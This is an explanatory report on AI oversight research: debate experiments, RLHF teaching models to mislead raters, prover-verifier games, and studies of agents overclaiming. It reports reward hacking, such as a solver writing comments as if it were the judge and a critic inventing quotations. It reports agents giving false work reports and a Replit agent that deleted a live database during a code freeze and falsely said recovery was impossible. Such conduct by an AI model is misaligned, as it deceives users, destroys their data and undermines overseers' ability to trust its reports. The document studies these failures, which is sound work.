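The code-hosting service GitHub has an AI review tool with a published detection rate, though the tool is for programmers. According to a Korean news report, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), GitHub has rebuilt its Copilot code review so that several AI reviewers examine the same change separately and the tool merges their comments. On a $3 budget, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, which leaves about one in three undetected.

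## Two AIs arguing before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two equally able AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Debate lets the user hear both sides, whereas a model that reviews another model's work usually gives a verdict that the user can only accept or reject. The setup deliberately recreates Goldman's problem of the novice and the two experts, under rules that should favour whichever expert is right.

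### Why the liar should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent needs to find only one that does not fit. The researchers tried this informally with a photograph that two debaters could see and the judge could not. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and one debater says it is a dog. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater replies that grass would continue above and below that spot. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, so the liar is eventually left with only claims that a pixel could disprove. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game.

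A debate can also reduce a question the judge could never answer to one they can. Irving and colleagues show this with counting prime numbers, but the same method would work for a year's takings at the bicycle shop. Suppose there are 1,024 receipts and one model gives their total. It must also give a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the opposing model identifies a wrong half. The first model then has to split that half, and so on. After ten splits the dispute is about a single receipt, so the owner has to check only that receipt and a few sums.

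Irving and colleagues describe the gain in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how hard they are to solve. A judge H who checks a single model's answer x to a question q can settle statements of the form

∃x H(q, x)

meaning that some answer exists which the judge would accept. With a debate, the statement becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

meaning that some opening exists such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further reply, and so on, until the judge accepts. With perfect debaters this covers a class of problems called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy only, since people misjudge arguments and real models do not play perfectly.

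Debate was intended mainly as a way to train models. A model that had learned to win debates by being truthful could then answer users without a debate. Most experiments with people leave out the training and test whether reading a debate improves a person's judgment.

### The comparison with a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. The consultant defends the wrong answer about half the time. Apart from that error rate, consultancy is much like asking a chatbot something you cannot check.

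The early successes came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and that more skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert judges in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text themselves. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from debaters quoting text the judge could not see. Quotations would do little for the bicycle shop's owner, who has the code but cannot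 read it.

### Judges who began with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and controlled nuclear fusion. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. The study analysed results from 507 human judges across five versions of the experiment.

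The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a wrong belief about the general topic. Each person first chose between two broad statements, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. Where one group was too large, the researchers dropped some of its responses at random. If most judges had already known the facts, a high final score would have been weak evidence that debate helps. The even split also let the researchers test both whether debate corrects wrong beliefs and whether it leads people to abandon correct ones.

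Each false statement was written to fit the false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to believe that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights, when in fact it banned them. That helps explain why judges in the main debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two statements.

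| | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

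Of the 54 judges who had the wrong answer before the debate, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who had the right answer switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, where judges heard from a single adviser, 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. These judges changed their minds about as readily in either direction, yet they gained the most confidence, so the advice gave them false reassurance.

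### What 58% is worth to a user

Guessing between the two options would score 50% on average, so 57.6% is a weak result. It is 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by nine points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in groups of this size about one time in four. The better evidence for debate is that far more people moved towards the truth than away from it.

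Suppose a user accepts an agent's answer only if it wins a debate, and judges right and wrong answers equally well, with 57.6% accuracy. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, out of 1,000 answers the user accepts about 85 of the 200 wrong ones and 461 of the 800 right ones. About 16% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% if the user had accepted everything, and the user rejects more than 300 right answers. At 65.3% accuracy, the figure for weighted voting, about 12% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

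The averages also depend on the mix of judges. Those with the right general belief ended at 70.2% accuracy. Those with the wrong one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below chance, and users with firm misconceptions are the ones who most need help. A judge's confidence was some guide to accuracy. In a pooled sample of judges who had read debates, very confident judgments (85 or more out of 100) were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total.

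Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of these questions correctly before reading any debate, so the human judges would have done better to ask it. Irving and colleagues had in mind questions where the user can't trust any model's unsupported answer, and questions about well-documented facts are a poor substitute. The study's researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

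### Juries of people and of models

Irving and colleagues suggested early on that several judges might correct each other's biases. Carro and colleagues tested this afterwards by combining the separate answers of three people who had read the same debate. If each judge is right with probability a and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

3a² − 2a³

For a = 0.576 this gives 61%, close to the 62.5% in the table. Reaching 90% would take about 70 such judges. When a is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy because it amplifies the shared mistake. Groups in which most members had the wrong general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after a majority vote.

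People who discussed a debate in small groups after reading it became more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore probably get it before discussing the debate with the other person.

Debate had mixed results when AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. To imitate people with misconceptions, the researchers also instructed models to hold the wrong general belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. These last figures are hard to interpret because a model told to hold a wrong belief may differ a lot from a person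 who actually holds it.

Panels of AI judges tended to follow their majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges with different models and personas improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating. Both the models and the personas varied, so either could explain the gain. The mix of models is a plausible explanation because copies of one model share errors.

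### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

People hold stronger views about masks and vaccines than about quantum computers. Rahman and colleagues asked 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. Judges again had two options, true and false. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them.

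| Share of judgments that were right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The paper's summary instead reports debate's final lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics. The leads differ mostly because consultancy harmed the mainstream group and helped the sceptics. The 4.7-point lead among the sceptics could be due to chance.

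In the consultancy sessions, a lone adviser often changed the judge's mind. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who were right switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the falsehood. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but the difference was too small to rely on.

People also judged how likely they were to be right more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

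### A critic helps if the judge checks what it says

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the uneven results, though all their judges were AI models. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Unlike the debaters in the experiments with people, the critic could choose its side. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models and scored the judges on macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

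On three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. On the other two pairs, debate made no difference. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections, for instance by working through the input that the critic said would make the program fail. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did some verification of their own in only 16% to 53% of their correct verdicts, down from 61% to 82% without a critic. The study covered only five pairs, and a better critic and a judge who tested its objections always occurred together or not at all, so the study can't show which matters more.

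Where debate worked, it lowered the judges' false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a practical tool could skip further rounds and use just one answer and one independent objection.

If people are similar, a critic helps a non-expert user more when it raises objections the user can test. The shop owner cannot test the claim that a database query lacks a lock, but the same fault may let two customers book the same three o'clock slot on Saturday, which the owner can test.

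### Persuasion that works for either side

A judge who cannot test an objection may judge it by how well it is worded. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with detective stories. Two models accused different suspects, and 369 people who had not read the story decided who was guilty. In most debates, one side used a deliberately persuasive style, such as longer speeches or professional-sounding jargon, while the facts of the case stayed the same. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

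The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure applies to rhetoric already selected for its effect. Training would select a debater in much the same way. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used the persuasive style, and those who could were less likely to agree with that side.

A defender of debate can reply that honest debaters may use the same techniques, so the effects would roughly cancel out. That would leave only the advantage of arguing for the truth, which seems to have been small in this study. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which averages out close to guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may instead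 be due to some stories being harder to judge.

Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those judges may just have been more careful readers, but the result fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate works when the judge has something to check.

### Arguments too long to settle

The receipts example works because the honest model can always find the half that contains the error. In other debates, a dishonest model could build an argument so tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Even if the debaters narrow the dispute to one small step, the judge may not understand it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen, where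 the judge may not know what the words in that step mean.

A related problem is that the original theory assumed the honest side could carry out an astronomically long calculation if the debate required it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest side can do vastly more. "Manageable" here means that the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

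A later design, prover–estimator debate, was designed to address obfuscated arguments directly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first full version of it with language models and tested it on long-text reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still found misaligned incentives. So this objection has been answered better in theory than in practice.

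### Training models to win

A judge's weaknesses matter more when the debaters are trained, because a model that practises against a judge for thousands of rounds will find them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to debate made judges more accurate. The most thorough test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means raising one's score by exploiting the judge's errors, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the score.

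A Gemini model solved competition-style maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions without knowing the answers. In the ordinary version, the solver earned a higher reward the more often the judge accepted its solution. Its accuracy rose for a while and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. It had learned tricks such as writing comments as if it were the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

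In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If the solver earned r, the critic earned 1 − r, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy held steady near its peak of 74.7%. The ordinary version reached 72.6%, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because on real tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

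The critic did not become honest, because the reward favoured attack. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely conceded anything. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but cut short explanations that might have helped the judge. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result in a parallel experiment on easier problems, where the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

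Debate training might therefore make an AI's answers more accurate without making it a useful critic. That could be acceptable if users only see the answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed. But it would be a poor basis for a tool that shows the debate to the shop owner, who is at least as easy to mislead about code as the weakened judge was about maths.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers. One critic, which only had to label solutions right or wrong, learned to do so accurately. Another had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

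## Training a model on the approval of people who cannot check it

The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned tricks that worked on an AI judge. Developers also train models on people's judgments, and people who cannot check an answer may reward the same sort of trick. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking people about every output would cost too much. Finally, the developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores.

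Suppose, as an invented example, that raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of badly argued wrong answers, and 65% of well-argued wrong answers. A model that is right half the time and argues badly for its wrong answers gets approval for 60% of its answers. If it learns to argue well for them, approval rises to 72.5%, although it gets no more answers right. To get the same rise by solving more problems, it would have to be right about 81% of the time, and training favours whichever change is easier to find.

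### The reading and programming tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained two small models, both now far out of date. For 250 questions per task, they asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. A passage runs to nearly 4,000 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so they only had time to search it. The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on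 their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a site where members of the public compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they approximated one with a crude rule. People in a pilot had judged programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests supplied with the problem. The rule's verdicts matched those of human judges (correlation 0.59) nearly as well as the judges' verdicts matched each other (0.63).

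| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change in correctness of −1.8. The paper's headline increases in false acceptance, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers in both tasks. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance.

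Carelessness does not seem to explain this rise. The ten programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but nine of the ten still made more errors. The researchers also calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't account for the rise.

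### How the trained models won approval

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which persuaded the rater. It also defended the same answer throughout, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed that it was unreliable.

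For someone testing an agent's work by hand, the more important change was in how wrong programs failed. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a person wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the person's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the person accepted the trained model's because it handled everything they tried. The trained model also wrote code with fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so people gave up on reading it and relied on their tests.

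The owner of the bicycle shop tests a booking site in much the same way, with a few ordinary bookings. An agent trained on the approval of such owners would learn to get ordinary bookings right, but it wouldn't learn to handle two people booking the same slot at once unless some owners happened to try it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate, and people's false acceptance rate rose much less, so the larger rise seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did only slightly better than chance on the models trained on human approval.

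### The shortened stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a serious problem with the experiment when they tried to build on it. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, according to the code, the reading model received only about the first tenth of a typical story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly and can only become more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

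They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the missing text and partly on something else in the old setup.

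The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repaired only the reading task with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human study. The faults they found in the programming task were milder. About a third of the problems were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

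Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article. The original paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard practice, so the criticism of its main claim seems right.

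The reply is partly right about non-expert users. A shop owner who approves a website without being able to read its code is like a reward model that was not given the story. But the agent can read the code, whereas Wen and colleagues' reading model usually lacked the text it needed. Neither experiment paired a model that could find the right answer with a rater who could not check it. The nearest evidence is probably Kenton and colleagues' training without a critic, because their solver turned to tricks even though it could solve most of the problems.

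Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study with newer models, but there is a well-known case from a commercial product. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, and validated even grandiose claims such as a user's claim to be God. Sycophancy is a different failure from a hidden bug, but it can also come from rewarding what people like.

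### A prover, a cheat and a small verifier

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids the rater's weaknesses, but it can make the model's work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those of less heavily trained models.

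The remedy was to also train for legibility, meaning how easily a reader with limited skill or time can tell whether a solution is correct. One large model is instructed to act either as a helpful prover, which tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, or as a sneaky prover, which tries to convince it with wrong ones. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover, that tries to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

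In each round, the verifier first trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions to problems whose answers the researchers already know. The provers then train against it. Their most convincing solutions, both right and wrong, go into the mixture for the next round, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. The sneaky prover supplies convincing mistakes, because a verifier trained only on obvious ones would be easy to fool.

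For each solution, let V′ be the verifier's score minus the average score for the batch. The prover's reward is

+V′ if V′ is positive and the answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)

−V′ if V′ is positive and the answer does not suit the role

−1 if V′ is zero or negative

This rule penalizes the helpful prover for a wrong solution that is more convincing than average, and the penalty grows with how convincing the solution is. Ordinary RLHF instead rewards convincing solutions whether or not they are right. The researchers also tested that approach, rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, and found no significant improvement in people's accuracy, though only in a pilot study with design flaws.

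The verifier's size matters. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

### What legibility cost

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, but by the end they did only about as well as they had with the model's solutions before any of this training. The method therefore prevented the loss of legibility that training for correctness had caused.

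The legible model was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. A user would have to decide whether to prefer a model that is wrong twice as often but whose errors are easier to spot. Suppose the user wrongly rejects the same share of correct solutions from both models. By the formula for what a passed check is worth, the legible model's accepted answers are then wrong less often only if the user misses less than three eighths as large a share of its errors, which is a lot to expect from clearer writing.

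The training also produces a sneaky prover that is skilled at making wrong solutions look right. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 / 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate owes $100. The division gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. The rest of the solution is sound. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month.

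School mathematics is about the easiest subject for this method. Every problem has a single known answer, so a program can check whether a solution is right, and both the rewards and the verifier's training depend on that check. The solutions are also short, and any adult can follow each step. A booking website has no known answer to check it against. If nobody knows that a site leaks phone numbers, the training will reward the helpful prover for it and teach the verifier to approve similar sites. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they trained on one dataset and did not test this.

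### Making answers checkable without making them worse

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they were asking too much of one piece of text, which had to be both the model's working and a proof for the reader. Kim and Lee separated the two. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form a verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. The translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a version of the older method. The scores are low because the models were small and old.

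The translator eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it has to keep the solver's answer even when the answer is wrong, as it was for 43% of the problems. In theory, the verifier would reject those answers. Kim and Lee didn't test people, so nobody knows whether a reader would notice the error or, as with the Magentic-UI checklist, trust a wrong answer more because it was better presented.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human work as the standard for readability. It rewards a model for being correct and for producing output that a second model can't distinguish from a person's. People fixing a bug, for example, usually change as little as possible, but training for correctness alone doesn't reward small changes. Shorter diffs would help programmers but would do little for someone who can't read a diff.

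A more direct approach is to measure which errors people miss and penalise those most. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, did this for models that answer questions about photographs. They had five volunteers judge each claim about a picture within 20 seconds. Most people notice when a caption calls a cloudy sky clear, but few can say whether a boat is wooden. In training, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned

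−c × (1 − a)

where a is the share of volunteers who judged that question correctly and c is a weight that the training adjusts as it goes. If all five had seen through the claim, an error cost nothing extra. If only one had, it cost 0.8c.

For one of the three models, accuracy on the questions that people found hard was 32.7% before training, 56.8% after ordinary training and 65.1% after training with the new penalty. Its overall accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 79.0%, so there was no legibility tax in this case. Across all three models, accuracy on the hard questions was 5.8 to 9.7 points higher with the penalty than with ordinary training. Ten people then looked for errors in the first model's descriptions without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the original version's errors. They caught a larger share of the errors that remained after the new training,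 and took less time to do it.

This is the most promising of the later results for non-expert users because it targets the errors they would accept. It still relies on known answers, and the penalty depends on how hard people found the question rather than how the model worded its mistake. Applied to websites, it would penalize faults like data leaks most heavily, because owners almost never notice them. But someone who could find the leaks would first have to label them.

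### Reports of work that was never done

By contrast, people can check an agent's report of what it did without knowing whether its conclusions are right. For example, the action record shows whether the agent opened the files for a review.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used this to test twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could take in all the files, and the instructions asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

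| Outcome of 1,140 reviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Incomplete, and the report did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Incomplete, but the report claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

Reports on incomplete reviews were misleading about 80% of the time. If a report mentioned no gaps, there was a 63% chance that the agent had skipped at least one file. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

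*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong. The most common kind was overstated success, at 69.3%. The study does not show that training on approval caused this, but it is what one would expect if graders reward reports that sound complete. The paper warns that an evaluator who credits a claimed achievement without looking at the records is rewarding the report instead of the work. A non-expert user would seldom know enough to challenge the report.

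Misleading reports may be much less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes cases of agents giving a false impression of success in real coding sessions as rare but not negligible. The problem is probably more common in long file reviews than in small edits, because the agent has more to skip.

Some developers' models are improving on the developers' own tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in Anthropic's test, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. Both figures can be right because the tests measure different things, but a user who had seen only the first would trust the agent's account of a long review far too much.

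A developer could train an agent using checks like Smyth and colleagues', rewarding it for reports that match its action record. This would need neither an answer key nor a rater who understands the work. But the reward would have to be stricter than the test, because an agent rewarded for opening every file could learn to read one line of each and truthfully claim to have looked at them all.

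## Apps built by people who do not read code: Replit, Lovable and Moltbook

The misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' test did no harm because the files and their defects were part of an experiment. But many people now build real software by describing what they want to an agent and never reading the code, which is called vibe coding. They rely on the agent's reports and on what they see on the screen, and both were misleading in three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

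### A deleted database and a wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent about nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. He runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses, and was using Replit, a service whose AI agent writes an app's code and manages its database.

There were problems before the deletion. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that by the fourth day the agent had produced fake reports, added people who did not exist, and built a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work. A few days later, in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and "lying about our unit test". Much of this would have looked like progress to someone who could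 not read the code.

Lemkin then declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin returned to the project to find the records gone, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, it confirmed that it had.

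The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was false, and the rollback worked. SaaStr later wrote that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". The agent had reported the deletion accurately, and Lemkin could not have told from its messages alone that its claim about the rollback was false.

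Lemkin called the false statements lies. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. That could explain the wrong answer about recovery, but it is unlikely to explain the invented people. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible reason for a failure without any record of the cause.

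Lemkin is a venture investor who writes on SaaStr about building software "as a non-developer". Fortune (2025) described Lemkin as a software engineer, but Lemkin claims no such background. Lemkin therefore seems a fair example of a non-expert user, though few such users could get a public reply from the company's chief executive within days.

The Stack was less sympathetic, pointing out that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he should have challenged the agent's claim. But challenging an agent only produces another answer from the agent. The guide was an independent source that Lemkin could have read without knowing any code.

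### Why backups help people who cannot check

A backup protects people who have no idea what went wrong, as long as they notice that something did and remember roughly when the data was last right. Suppose the bicycle shop has 5,000 bookings on file, takes 20 more a day, and copies its database every night. If the agent deletes everything, the owner can restore the last copy and lose at most about 20 bookings, whatever the agent says about the cause.

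Suppose also that such a deletion has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Without a backup, the expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000, or 100 bookings. A checker that prevents half of these deletions lowers the expected loss to 50 bookings, while the nightly copy lowers it to 0.4 or less. The owner can tell that the copy is worth having without knowing how often the agent fails, but the value of a passed check depends heavily on that rate.

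A separate test database gives stronger protection, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete customers' records by mistake. Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and live data, and SaaStr says it never thought to ask about this. Lemkin had relied on instructions instead, repeating the key one eleven times in capital letters, but instructions protect data only if the agent follows them.

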